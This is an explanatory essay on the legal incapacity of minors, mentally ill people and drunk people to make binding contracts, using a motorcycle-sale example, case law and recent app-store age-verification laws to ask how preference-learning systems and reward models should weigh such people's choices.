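# Legal Incapacity of Minors, Mentally Impaired and Intoxicated People, and What It Tells a System That Learns Preferences

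## What is legal incapacity, and why would a system that learns preferences care about it?

Legal incapacity is the condition of people whose choices do not fully bind them in law because they are too young, too mentally impaired or too drunk to decide properly. It comes up most often with contracts, which are agreements that courts will enforce. LibreTexts' *Capacity*, an open textbook chapter on business law, gives the usual reason, which is that a contract is a meeting of minds and it is unreasonable to hold people to an agreement they could not understand. Software that infers what people want from their choices also receives choices from these people, and its designers have to decide how much weight to give those choices.

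Suppose a dealer sells three used motorcycles of the same model in one week, for 4,000 dollars each. The first buyer is a boy of 16. The second is a woman in a manic episode, a phase of bipolar disorder in which people sleep little, feel unusually capable and often spend heavily. The third is a man who has been drinking since noon. Each asked for the motorcycle and paid for it, and a month later each wants the money back. A sober, healthy adult who merely regretted the purchase would have no legal grounds for getting the money back.

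The boy has the easiest claim. In most American states a minor is anyone under 18, and minors can cancel their contracts while still under age or within a reasonable time afterwards. The woman's claim depends on her state of mind on the day and on where she lives. Nolo, an American publisher of legal guides, notes that state courts use different tests of mental capacity, which can give different results in cases of bipolar disorder. The drunk man has the weakest claim. Courts usually hold people to deals they made while voluntarily drunk, unless the buyer was too drunk to understand the nature and consequences of the deal and a sober seller exploited him.

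If a claim succeeds, the contract is usually voidable rather than void. LibreTexts defines a void contract as one that never had legal effect and that neither side can enforce. A voidable contract is valid until the protected party cancels it (lawyers say "disaffirms"), and the other party has no right to cancel. If the motorcycle turns out to be a collector's item, the boy can keep it and the dealer can't undo the sale. So the law leaves the boy's choice in place but lets him take it back.

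### Three tests of capacity

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision, and the law requires it before treating that decision as the person's own. The Law Commission of England and Wales (1991), in *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making*, distinguished three ways to test for it.

A status test depends only on whether someone belongs to a class, such as people under 18 or people with a certain diagnosis. The boy's claim relies on a status test. These tests are crude, but they are quick and cheap to apply to a whole population, which is why every country with elections has a voting age.

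A functional test asks whether this person can understand, weigh and communicate this decision at this time. The woman and the drunk man both face something like this test. Someone may have the capacity to buy lunch but not a house, or may lack capacity on Friday night and have it on Saturday. The Law Commission found that this approach had by far the most informed support, and Parliament later wrote it into the Mental Capacity Act 2005 for England and Wales. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) describe the Act's test as looking at the decision-making process itself.

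English law rejects, in principle, any outcome test, which infers incapacity from the content of a choice, such as deciding that a woman lacked capacity because she bought a motorcycle that seemed a foolish purchase. Capacity depends on whether she understood what she was doing, even if the choice was unwise. *Mental capacity* (2018), a review article from the Royal College of Psychiatrists, adds that a doctor who judges patients by whether their decisions look rational is testing the doctor's own idea of rationality as much as the patient's. A program that discounted every choice it failed to predict would have the same fault, because it could never learn that its predictions were wrong.

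Status and outcome still have a lesser role. The Law Commission quoted an American presidential commission on medical ethics, which said that belonging to a high-risk group or making a very odd decision should alert an assessor but not settle whether the person has capacity.

### Mill's exception

The same groups appear in the best-known philosophical defence of leaving people alone, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may interfere with adults to protect others but not merely for their own good. In chapter 5 he considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to fail and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists of doing what one wants, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is only risky, the bystander may warn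 him but must then let him cross, since only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger.

Mill says that second rule does not protect someone who is "a child, or delirious, or in some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents the full use of his powers of reflection. The boy fits the first description. The manic buyer plausibly fits the last, as would a very drunk one, though Mill does not mention drink here.

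In the first half of the bridge example, the bystander can stop the man because his action obviously conflicts with what he wants. He wants to cross and believes the bridge will hold, but it will not. In the second half, any conflict is no longer obvious, and the man's own decision is the best guide anyone has to what he wants. The exception covers people whose decisions may be a poor guide to what they want. A preference learner has to deal with all of these cases, usually with much less information than a bystander at a bridge has.

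### How a preference learner works

A preference learner is an algorithm that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. One important use is training language models. In the standard procedure, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes it, a person picks the better of two candidate answers. Developers then train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, so that the differences in score predict the picks. The more general version of the task is inverse reinforcement learning, which takes a record of what someone did and finds the reward function they were trying to maximise. A reward function assigns numbers to actions or outcomes.

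A designer cannot infer a reward function from a record of actions alone. The designer first has to assume a planner, meaning the process, rational or not, that turns a person's wants into actions. The algorithm then searches for wants that would have led that planner to produce the recorded behaviour. If the designer assumes a perfectly rational planner, the algorithm will infer that the boy, the woman and the man all wanted a motorcycle more than 4,000 dollars.

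Hardly anyone assumes perfect rationality. The standard model lets people make mistakes at random. For a choice between options A and B, worth u_A and u_B to the person, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

where β, the rationality parameter, says how strongly choices follow preferences. At β = 0 the probability is one half whatever the person wants, so the choice reveals nothing. As β grows, the person picks the preferred option more and more reliably; with a gap of 1 between the options, β = 1 gives 73% and β = 5 gives over 99%. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry or logit model, and people in machine learning often call such a chooser "Boltzmann-rational" or "noisily rational".

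It is tempting to stop here, give the drunk man a low β, and call the problem solved. There are two difficulties.

One limitation is that β describes only noise. It can flatten the odds between options, but it cannot make someone reliably choose the worse one. Mania may well do that, by pushing someone consistently towards spending. If a man buys something useless every Friday night, a noisy-choice model with a fixed β will infer from the repetition that he values useless things. The model is also a poor picture of limited human reasoning in general. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would need an exact estimate of what every action is worth, which people do not have.

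The other difficulty is how to obtain the lower β. Xing shows that choices reveal only the product of β and the gap in value. If someone picks A and B equally often, they may value the two equally, or one may be far better and they may be unable to tell. More choices of the same kind improve the estimate of the product but don't help separate β from the gap in value.

Xing reanalysed an experiment that gets round this problem. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The equivalent of β for each person, estimated from how sharply their answers tracked the true difference, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. This is good evidence against using one β for everybody, at least for perceptual tasks. But the measurement was possible only because the experimenter had set the angles and knew the right answers, and there are no known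 right answers in the motorcycle case.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reached a rather discouraging conclusion about inferring preferences from behaviour alone. They suppose that the observer already knows the person's complete policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so further observation of behaviour could not help. They then look for pairs of a planner and a reward function that together produce this policy.

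Consider one buyer with two options, to buy the motorcycle or keep the money, who buys. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for buying | Reward for keeping the money | Behaviour | What a helpful system should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Buys | Help with the purchase |
| Takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Buys | Prevent the purchase |
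| Buys, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Buys | Nothing; the buyer has no preference |

The first theorem generalises the last row. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Using an earlier result about corrupted reward signals, Armstrong and Mindermann also show that whatever the system does, its regret (the value lost compared with the best it could have done) is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that the behaviour hasn't ruled out.

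The second part of the paper explains why preferring simple theories, the usual scientific way to choose among those that fit the data, fails here. Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits the policy generates that policy, so the policy cannot be much more complex than the simplest such pair. All three pairs in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the simplest pairs that fit it, in any reasonable programming language.

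Program length doesn't determine the sign of the reward either. If we reverse the reward in the correct pair and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same. The program is also about as long as before, because the planner's rule changes by only one word, from "takes the higher" to "takes the lower".

The paper also gives a more realistic example than a planner that pursues the opposite of its goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. She can call or fold, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and his confident manner has persuaded her that his hand is better. Both versions of Alice are sensible and make the same call, although one wants to win the hand and the other wants to lose it.

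Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the *reasonable* pair, the one people would recognise as a fair account of someone's wants and weaknesses, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that such an account would have to contain a great deal of detail about human bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what a person will pay for chocolate compared with wine. This shows that the reasonable account is long, but not that something shorter would generate the same behaviour, and human behaviour may be complicated enough that nothing shorter does. If so, a preference for simplicity would at least favour the reasonable pair. How much that would help depends on how much shorter it is than the others, because the usual simplicity prior halves a pair's starting probability for each additional bit of program length. Since all these pairs predict the same behaviour,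 no later observation of it would change the odds. The theorem that any reward fits, and the near-tie between a reward and its opposite, do not depend on the conjecture.

Economists had encountered a related problem earlier. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces results from the 1990s onwards showing that more than one combination of rewards, beliefs and patience can explain the same choices over time unless the analyst adds restrictions. Beliefs matter particularly for the manic buyer, who may want just what she always wanted but be convinced that she can resell the motorcycle for ten times the price.

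The result implies that watching the drunk man for longer won't reveal what he wants. Suppose the system has years of data in which he always refuses the motorcycle sober and always buys it drunk. He may want to keep his money, but drinking disrupts his planner. His planner could instead work perfectly while his wants change with each glass. Or he may have wanted the motorcycle all along but been too timid to buy it sober. All three explanations fit every purchase and refusal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar ambiguity in an appendix on manipulation, where a switch in the environment records whether someone has tampered with the person. Either the reward changes when the switch flips, or the reward stays the same and the behaviour no longer matches it.

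### Why the law is a candidate

Most people would choose the first reading of the drunk man without hesitation, and a court would too if he was drunk enough. His behaviour alone cannot settle which reading is right, so they must also be relying on an assumption about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They point out that people constantly judge one another irrational and that these judgements often agree, which would be hard to explain unless people share many such assumptions. They propose finding a small set of these assumptions, building them into the system, and having it learn the rest from data.

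The paper does not discuss law, but the law of incapacity records shared judgements about when a choice should not count in the ordinary way. People have argued over those judgements in court for centuries, with money at stake on both sides. The law also provides evidence that a record of purchases lacks. In a functional assessment, somebody asks the woman what she thinks she is buying, what it will cost her and why she wants it. Her answers are evidence about the planner, separate from the choice itself. This is a little like telling the two versions of Alice apart by seeing whether she was counting cards or watching Bob's face. The answers still need interpretation, and the interpreter brings normative assumptions too.

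Judgements of rationality, including legal ones, should be used with caution. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these judgements vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. Legal judgements have also been badly wrong. The Law Commission lists married women, along with minors and those "of unsound mind", among the people who once lacked capacity. A preference learner built on that law would have assumed that marriage impaired a woman's ability to act on her preferences.

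### Authority and evidential weight

The married woman's case also shows that a choice has two properties that are easy to confuse. Its authority is its power to bind the chooser and to require others to respect it. Its evidential weight is how much it should change an observer's beliefs about what the chooser wants. A wife's signature in 1800 had little authority, but it was as good evidence of what she wanted as her husband's signature was of what he wanted.

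Mill uses both ideas. He respects people's choices partly because a person's "voluntary choice is evidence that what he so chooses is desirable", or at least endurable, to him. But he writes this while discussing a man who sells himself into slavery, a contract Mill thinks the law is right not to enforce, even for a sane adult. One of his reasons is that a slave cannot leave, so his staying is not evidence that he still finds his situation bearable, as it would be for a man in a job he could quit.

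Courts decide whether a choice has legal authority partly for reasons unrelated to the chooser's mind. A contract textbook from Oxford University Press describes a tension between protecting the incapacitated person and not being too harsh on someone who dealt with that person fairly. According to the Law Commission, English law resolved this tension by holding a mentally incapable buyer to the contract unless she could prove that the seller knew of her incapacity. So if two women in the same manic state buy the same motorcycle, one from a dealer who knows about her illness and one from a dealer who does not, only the first can escape the contract, even though both purchases provide the same evidence about their buyers.

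The order can even reverse. Suppose the boy has saved for two years, read every review and test-ridden four models, while the drunk man pointed at the nearest motorcycle. The boy's purchase is the easiest of the three to undo, but it is very likely the best evidence of what its buyer wants. The man probably has to keep his motorcycle, though his pointing is weak evidence of whether he wanted one.

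A system that learns preferences needs to know how strongly a choice indicates what a person prefers, but the law of incapacity mostly decides whether the person had the authority to make that choice. These legal decisions, or the tests and reasons behind them, may still show which choices the system should give less weight, and how much less. That depends on what the rules measure and on how reliable the choices of minors, mentally impaired people and drunk people are.

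## When can a minor undo a contract?

In England, the United States and other common-law countries, a minor can undo most contracts without giving a reason. Lawyers call this the infancy doctrine, because "infant" is the old legal word for anyone under age. The 16-year-old boy who bought the motorcycle only has to show how old he was, not that he misunderstood the price, was pushed by the dealer or overpaid. *Minor Restrictions* (Preston and Crowther, 2012) explains the doctrine on the grounds that minors are easier to exploit than adults and less able to grasp what a contract commits them to. A court can decide the boy's claim without knowing whether 16-year-olds actually choose worse than adults, which is a question for experiments.

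Preston and Crowther also defend the bright line on grounds of cost. A dealer who sells to teenagers every week can afford a long dispute about whether one of them was mature enough to buy a motorcycle, but the teenager usually can't. A right he could prove only through expensive litigation would be worth little to him.

Only the boy can cancel the contract, and he can do it by telling the dealer, returning the motorcycle or suing for his money. He has until a reasonable time after he turns 18, and how long that is depends on the contract and on what he has done in the meantime.

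Once he is 18 he can also ratify the contract, which means confirming it as an adult, and he then loses the right to cancel. He can ratify in words, but courts also infer ratification from conduct, such as using the goods or making further payments. In *Jones v. Dressel* (1981), a 17-year-old in Colorado had signed a contract with a skydiving company that included a promise not to sue it. He turned 18 the next month, and about ten months later he boarded one of the company's planes, which crashed. The Colorado Supreme Court held that he had ratified the whole contract, including the promise not to sue, by using the company's facilities as an adult.

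Continuing with a contract after turning 18 does not always ratify it. In *Coughenour v. Del Taco* (2020), a restaurant worker in California had agreed at 16 to take any dispute with her employer to private arbitration instead of court. She worked there for about four months after turning 18, then left and sued. The California Court of Appeal held that her lawsuit cancelled the arbitration agreement in time, and that she had not ratified it by working those months as an adult.

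The skydiver's case shows the danger of inferring too much from ratification. Boarding the plane strongly suggested that he still liked skydiving, but it was weak evidence that he had thought again about his promise not to sue.

Silence is even harder to interpret, because its legal effect depends on the default. An American who keeps the motorcycle and says nothing for long enough after turning 18 will usually have ratified the purchase. *Incapacity* (McKendrick, 2022) describes two defaults in English law. Most contracts bind a former minor only if he ratifies them within a reasonable time of turning 18, but contracts for shares or for an interest in land bind him unless he disclaims them. So a young man who bought a motorcycle and signed a lease at 17, then ignores both the unpaid bill and the lease, escapes the bill but remains a tenant.

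### What does the minor have to give back?

Suppose the boy paid 4,000 dollars in cash for the motorcycle, rode it for six months, damaged it in a fall, and now cancels the contract when it is worth 1,500. In most American states, he returns the damaged motorcycle and gets the full 4,000 back. Preston and Crowther state the majority rule as allowing the adult to demand only whatever physical part of the goods the minor still has.

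The Wisconsin Supreme Court applied this rule in *Halbman v. Lemke* (1980). A minor had agreed to buy a used Oldsmobile for $1,250 and paid $1,100 of it when the engine failed. A garage later removed the engine to cover an unpaid repair bill, and vandals wrecked what remained. The seller still had to refund the $1,100. The court thought making minors pay for lost value would indirectly bind them to contracts the law lets them escape.

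Other courts make the minor pay for use and depreciation. In *Dodson v. Shrader* (1992), a 16-year-old in Tennessee bought a used pickup truck for 4,900 dollars. About nine months later a mechanic suspected a burnt valve, but the boy kept driving, and the engine blew up within about a month. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that the seller could deduct reasonable compensation for use, depreciation and careless damage from the refund if the deal was fair, nobody had taken advantage of the minor, and the minor had paid for the goods and used them. Under that rule the motorcycle buyer might get back only 1,500 dollars.

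The *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* went further in 2011. A Restatement is a summary of American law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, which courts often follow but do not have to. Under section 33, an adult who dealt with a minor in good faith and on reasonable terms can claim the value of what the minor received, as far as necessary to prevent unjust enrichment. This applies even if the adult knew the buyer was a minor and the goods were a luxury. A boy who bought on credit, paid nothing and wrecked what he bought could therefore owe money, whereas the majority rule would let him return the wreck and owe nothing. Preston and Crowther cite the contracts scholar Joseph Perillo, who found little or no support for a rule like section 33 outside New Hampshire.

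Preston and Crowther's main objection is that under the new rule, minors would have to argue about good faith and fair prices instead of just proving their age, and many would settle to avoid that dispute. Section 33 lets a court limit or refuse payment where it would defeat the purpose of the incapacity rules, but they reply that a minor would have to pay for a lawsuit to get the old protection back.

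One reason for the change, according to the Restatement's official comment, is that people who can't bind themselves may lose access to deals that would help them. Preston and Crowther say this is false because a minor's contract is voidable, not void. That's a fair legal point, but a dealer who might have to refund the full price of a wrecked motorcycle still has good reason not to sell to a 16-year-old at all. Preston and Crowther themselves say the doctrine is meant partly to discourage such sales.

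English law is much less generous to the boy who has already paid. In *Steinberg v Scala (Leeds) Ltd* (1923), a minor bought shares, cancelled the contract and asked for her money back. The Court of Appeal let her cancel but refused the refund because the shares had some value. A minor can recover money only on the same grounds as an adult, such as getting nothing in return. If the motorcycle buyer had paid cash in England and ridden the motorcycle for six months, he would probably get nothing back. If he had bought it on credit, he could refuse to pay, but a court could order him under the Minors' Contracts Act 1987 to return the motorcycle or any property he got in exchange for it. McKendrick suggests a possibly better rule, under which minors always recover what they paid if they restore the value of what they received.

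### What do the exceptions depend on?

Some contracts bind minors from the start. The oldest exception covers necessaries, which are goods and services suited to the minor's condition in life and actual needs. Food, clothing and medical care are the usual examples, though in America they generally count only when a parent or guardian can't or won't provide them.

The best-known English case is *Nash v Inman* (1908). Nash was a tailor in Savile Row, a London street famous for expensive tailoring. Inman, a Cambridge undergraduate who was still a minor, bought about £145 worth of clothes from him on credit, including eleven waistcoats. When Nash sued for the money, Inman's defence was that he was a minor. Nash then had to prove that the clothes suited a young man in Inman's position and that Inman did not already have enough such clothes. The trial judge heard that Inman had plenty and directed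 the jury to find in his favour. The Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the result, and Lord Justice Buckley described the waistcoats as "of an extravagant and ridiculous style" for a boy in Inman's position.

The same goods can be necessaries for one minor and not for another. In *Peters v Fleming* (1840), the court let a jury decide that rings, pins and a watch chain were necessaries for the son of a rich member of Parliament. An outfit that Inman did not need might have been a necessary for a student without enough clothes.

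Even when the goods are necessaries, the minor owes only a reasonable price. If Inman had lacked a winter coat and Nash had sold him one for £10 when £6 was fair, Inman would have owed £6. Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton concluded that the duty to pay is hardly contractual, and that the law imposes it because someone has met the minor's need. Lord Justice Buckley thought instead that minors have a limited capacity to contract for necessaries. The reasonable-price rule fits Fletcher Moulton's account better, since a court enforcing Inman's agreement would normally enforce the agreed price.

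On either account, the exception for necessaries shows very little about how well the minor chose. Inman won because he did not need the eleven waistcoats he ordered, and the court could reach that result without doubting that he wanted them. Ordering that many is fairly good evidence that he did. A preference learner that treated purchases of necessaries as reliable choices and all others as noise would learn what minors need and miss most of what they like.

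English law also holds minors to contracts of employment that benefit them. In *Clements v London and North Western Railway Company* (1894), a young porter had joined his employer's accident insurance scheme and given up certain rights to sue. The scheme covered more accidents but paid less for some, and the Court of Appeal held him to it because it benefited him overall. In *De Francesco v Barnum* (1890), a girl of 14 had apprenticed herself for seven years to a teacher of stage dancing, who did not have to find her work or support her when she had none. She could not marry during that time, or perform for anyone else without his permission. The judge held that such terms did not bind her.

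In these employment cases, the judges applied an outcome test, which English law rejects in principle for adults. They examined what the porter and the dancer had agreed to, without considering how either had decided. A minor's age alone allows a court to review the contract, and the contract's terms then determine whether it is binding.

In some American states, a minor who fraudulently claims to be an adult loses the right to cancel the contract, while in others the adult has to sue separately for fraud. Where the minor loses that right, the adult must usually have had good reason to believe the lie, because adults are expected to know that teenagers lie about their age to get things they want. In England, the contract does not bind the minor even after a deliberate lie. In *R Leslie Ltd v Sheill* (1914), a minor borrowed £400 from moneylenders by pretending to be an adult, and the court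 refused to make him repay it because that would have amounted to enforcing the loan. A year earlier, in *Stocks v Wilson*, another court had ordered a minor who got furniture by the same lie to hand over the £130 he had raised from it. McKendrick calls the relationship between the two cases uneasy. The difficulty in both was how to treat an innocent adult fairly, though the lie may have been good evidence of how much the minor wanted the money or the furniture.

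### Systems that vary with age and transaction

Several countries outside the Anglo-American tradition divide childhood into stages, and Scotland has its own scheme. A minor who bought a $4,000 motorcycle would get a different result in each.

| System | Stages | The motorcycle at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No capacity under 7; limited capacity from 7 to 17; full capacity at 18 | Has no effect until his parents approve, unless he pays in full with money they let him spend on it |
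| China | No capacity under 8; limited capacity from 8 to 17; full capacity at 18, or at 16 for those who live mainly on their own earnings | Probably needs a guardian's approval, unless he supports himself |
| Scotland | Ordinary transactions under 16; full capacity at 16 | Binds him, but a court can set it aside if it was seriously harmful |
| Most American states | Limited capacity until 18 | Takes effect at once, but he can cancel |

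Under the German Civil Code, a child under 7 cannot make a contract, even for sweets. From 7 to 17, a minor can act alone only if the transaction brings purely a legal advantage. Accepting a bicycle as a gift usually qualifies, but buying a 500-euro bicycle for 50 euros does not, because the minor takes on a duty to pay. Any other contract has no effect until a parent approves it. The seller can ask the parents to decide, and if they don't answer within two weeks, the law treats them as having refused.

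But under section 110 of the Code, the "pocket-money rule", a contract is valid from the start if the minor fully performs it with money that a parent provided for that purpose or to spend freely. A purchase on credit does not qualify until the minor has paid the last instalment. In 1910 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, heard the case of a minor who bought a lottery ticket with his pocket money, won, and spent most of the winnings on a car. It held that permission to spend the pocket money did not extend to the car.

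China's Civil Code of 2020 relies more on judgement. From the age of 8, minors can make transactions on their own if these purely benefit them or suit their age and intelligence. A guardian has to approve anything else. A 15-year-old can therefore buy things that a 9-year-old cannot, although both belong to the same legal class. A court has to decide where the limit falls for each child.

Under the Age of Legal Capacity (Scotland) Act 1991, someone under 16 can make a contract of a kind that people of the same age and circumstances commonly make, provided the terms are not unreasonable. Most other contracts by under-16s are void, so nobody can confirm them later. The Act also lets a child make a will from the age of 12. A child can consent to medical treatment if a doctor thinks the child understands it, which is much like the English test of "Gillick competence".

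People in Scotland have full legal capacity at 16, but until they turn 21 they can ask a court to set aside a "prejudicial transaction" they made at 16 or 17. They must show that a reasonably prudent adult in the same circumstances would not have made it, and that it has caused or is likely to cause them substantial harm. In *X v British Broadcasting Corporation* (2005), a young woman had agreed at 17 to appear in a courtroom documentary. She had dyslexia and a drug problem and had not seen a solicitor. The court granted her a temporary order because her claim had a real prospect of success.

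The rules in all these systems, like the common-law exceptions, depend on the transaction as well as the person. A 15-year-old in Scotland can buy a cinema ticket but not a house. This is hard to reconcile with giving each person a single rationality parameter, β. If the law's distinctions track reliability at all, a minor's β should be higher for familiar purchases than for unfamiliar ones. But some of the distinctions depend more on how much the minor could lose, and a child may know which of two expensive bicycles she prefers.

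### How does the doctrine work online?

Minors now make many of their contracts by tapping a screen. An early case over such contracts was *I.B. v. Facebook*, in federal court in California. A mother had let her son charge 20 dollars to her credit card for an online game. The card was then charged several hundred dollars more for further purchases, which, according to the lawsuit, the boy thought he was making with game money. In 2012 the judge let the families pursue their claim that minors could cancel such purchases.

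The boy's age was enough to support that claim. His mistake matters much more to an observer who wants to know what he valued. If he believed the extra items were free, buying them shows that he wanted them but not that he would have paid a dollar for them.

Terms of service are harder, because the minor often has nothing to return. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2008), high-school students had to submit essays to Turnitin, a website that checks for plagiarism and keeps copies. They clicked to accept its terms, wrote on their essays that they did not consent to the archiving, and sued for copyright infringement. A federal judge in Virginia held that they could not escape the terms after benefiting from the service. This ruling does not fit the majority rule as Preston and Crowther state it, under which a minor only has to return tangible goods. The students' clicks were also very weak evidence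 of their preferences, since they had to click to get a grade and had objected in writing.

A minor may have to go to arbitration even to argue that her age frees her from an arbitration clause. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a girl who had joined Snapchat at 11 by claiming to be older brought a privacy claim in court, and Snap invoked the arbitration clause in its terms. The federal appeals court in Chicago reasoned that a minor's contract is voidable, not void, so an agreement existed, and its terms left the arbitrator to decide whether her age let her out of it.

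Several American states have responded by requiring app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something inside it. Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed these "app store accountability acts" in 2025, and Alabama followed in 2026. *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that they cover nearly all publicly available apps. The Texas act also prohibits an app store from enforcing terms of service against a minor who accepted them without parental consent, so the minor no longer has to cancel the agreement.

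Under the acts, the kind of transaction matters much less than it does under the German or Scottish rules. Texas sorts apps into four age bands, but the bands only inform parents. A 17-year-old needs parental consent for a free weather app, just as an 8-year-old does for a game with many in-app purchases.

The court cases centre on that breadth. In December 2025 a federal judge in Austin, Robert Pitman, blocked the Texas act because it likely violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. He compared the act to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a child could enter or buy a book (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). A federal appeals court suspended his order on 28 May 2026, and the act took effect.

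The Fifth Circuit gave its reasons in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* on 4 June 2026. The court thought the act probably regulates commercial transactions, which the First Amendment protects less strongly than other speech. In its view, this includes free apps, because users give their personal data in exchange. The order also quotes a complaint that minors give up the right to sue through arbitration clauses "no child can understand". The court was predicting who would probably win, and has yet to decide whether the act is constitutional.

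The Supreme Court declined to intervene on 6 July, in a pair of one-sentence orders from Justice Samuel Alito (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). The appeals court heard full argument on 4 August. Swift reported in *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* (2026) that the judges seemed to be considering whether to send the case back to Pitman.

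The other three acts have not yet taken effect. Most of the dates below come from *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley.

| State | Takes effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 28 May 2026 | In force during the appeal |
| Alabama | 1 January 2027 | Under challenge in federal court |
| Utah | 6 May 2027 | Challengers dropped their case after the state gave up its own power to enforce the act, leaving enforcement to private lawsuits |
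| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | Delayed by a year; only the attorney general can enforce it |

The Alabama challenge comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that is also suing Texas. CCIA (2026) argues that the act would make adults and teenagers prove their age before reaching ordinary information. In November, the state's attorney general, Steve Marshall, asked parents to help write the rules for enforcing the act, according to Everett (2026) in *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*.

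### A provisional choice

Ignoring a minor's choice means treating it as if the minor had never made it. German law does this for a 6-year-old, and Scots law does it for a 15-year-old who tries to buy a house. The common law instead leaves the 16-year-old's motorcycle purchase in place unless he reverses it, so he doesn't have to do anything if he is happy with it.

The boy's choice is therefore provisional, and he makes the final decision himself when he is older. In Germany, his parents make that decision at first, but if the contract is still waiting for approval when he turns 18, his own approval replaces theirs. The app-store acts are closer to the German model than to the common law because they require a parent's decision before the minor's contract, rather than relying on the minor's own decision afterward.

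Letting the boy decide once he is an adult fits the idea that his preferences matter and only his judgement as a minor is in doubt. It also produces new evidence of those preferences, because if he confirms the purchase, he has chosen the motorcycle twice. A decision to cancel is harder to interpret, because by 18 he may want different things and he knows how the purchase turned out. The buyers in *Halbman* and *Dodson* both cancelled after their engines failed, so their decisions are weak evidence of what either boy wanted when he paid.

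## When do mental illness and drunkenness undo a contract?

The boy who bought the motorcycle only has to prove his age, but the manic woman and the drunk man have to prove what state they were in when they signed, and often how much of it the dealer could see. American courts usually start from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that a private body published in 1981. Section 13 covers people under guardianship, section 15 covers mental illness, and section 16 covers intoxication.

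### Guardianship

A guardian is someone a court appoints to manage another person's affairs. Under section 13, people whose property is under guardianship because of mental illness cannot make contracts. CALI's *Incapacity Defenses*, a lesson for American law students, describes any contract they sign as void. If a court had given the woman a guardian in January, her purchase in June would have no legal effect, even if she had been well for months and had bargained the dealer down.

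This is a status test, although a judge assigns the status to one person at a time. The grounds for assigning it have sometimes been loose. *Contractual Capacity of a Ward*, an American law-review article, explains that a court could appoint a guardian without finding insanity, but not merely because a family disliked how someone used his property. Woodward, in *The Law Of Quasi Contracts*, lists spendthrifts beside lunatics and drunkards among those who lost their capacity this way. A court took away a spendthrift's power to contract because of his record of foolish purchases.

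One defence of the rule is that a guardian cannot protect property that the ward can still sign away. Meiklejohn (1989), in *Contractual and Donative Capacity*, reports an objection by the law professor Henry Weihofen, who wanted guardianship to create only a presumption of incapacity. Weihofen pointed out that guardianship hearings are often short and uncontested, so they are poor evidence of someone's condition at the time, let alone a year later. The two arguments don't really conflict, because a guardian may need full control of the property even if the order proves little about the ward's judgement.

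In most states, a contract made by a mentally incapacitated person who has no guardian is voidable, though a minority of states still treat it as void. The difference mattered in the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Hernandez v. Banks* (2013). In March 2001 an elderly woman, Patricia Speleos, leased a house to a couple for $500 a month, with an option to buy it for $50,000. In the same month she signed away seven properties, worth over half a million dollars on the tax rolls, for $41,000. A company that later acquired the house tried to remove the tenants by arguing that she had lacked capacity and the lease was therefore void. The court overruled a still-binding 1892 decision by an older District court and held that such contracts are only voidable. Only Speleos or her representatives could have canceled the lease, and they had not, so the company could not use her illness to evict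 the tenants.

Sean Scott (2020), an American legal scholar, proposes going back to relying on guardianship alone, so that only people who were under full guardianship when they signed could plead mental incapacity. Eboni Nelson, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, explains Scott's reasoning that sellers who fear cancellation may avoid customers with disabilities, and that jurors may judge those customers by stereotype. People like the manic woman would lose this defence and have to rely on others, such as undue influence, unless a court had already placed them under full guardianship.

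### Understanding and control

Section 15 makes a contract voidable if, because of mental illness or defect, a person

- cannot understand its nature and consequences in a reasonable manner (the cognitive limb), or
- cannot act in a reasonable manner in relation to it, and the other party has reason to know of the condition (the volitional limb).

If the woman thinks her 4,000 dollars is a deposit that the dealer will return in September, she has misunderstood the deal. She can cancel if her illness caused the misunderstanding, even if she seemed well. If she instead knows the price and knows she can't afford it, but cannot stop herself, she has to use the volitional limb and show that the dealer had some sign of her condition.

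The cognitive test is the older of the two, but courts had long added a rule about delusions. Green (1941), in *Judicial Tests of Mental Incompetency*, describes an Illinois husband who deeded all his property to one son because of a delusion that his wife was sleeping with the local undertaker. He understood what a deed was, but the court set it aside because the delusion had led him to sign it. A delusion unrelated to the deal would not have been grounds for doing so.

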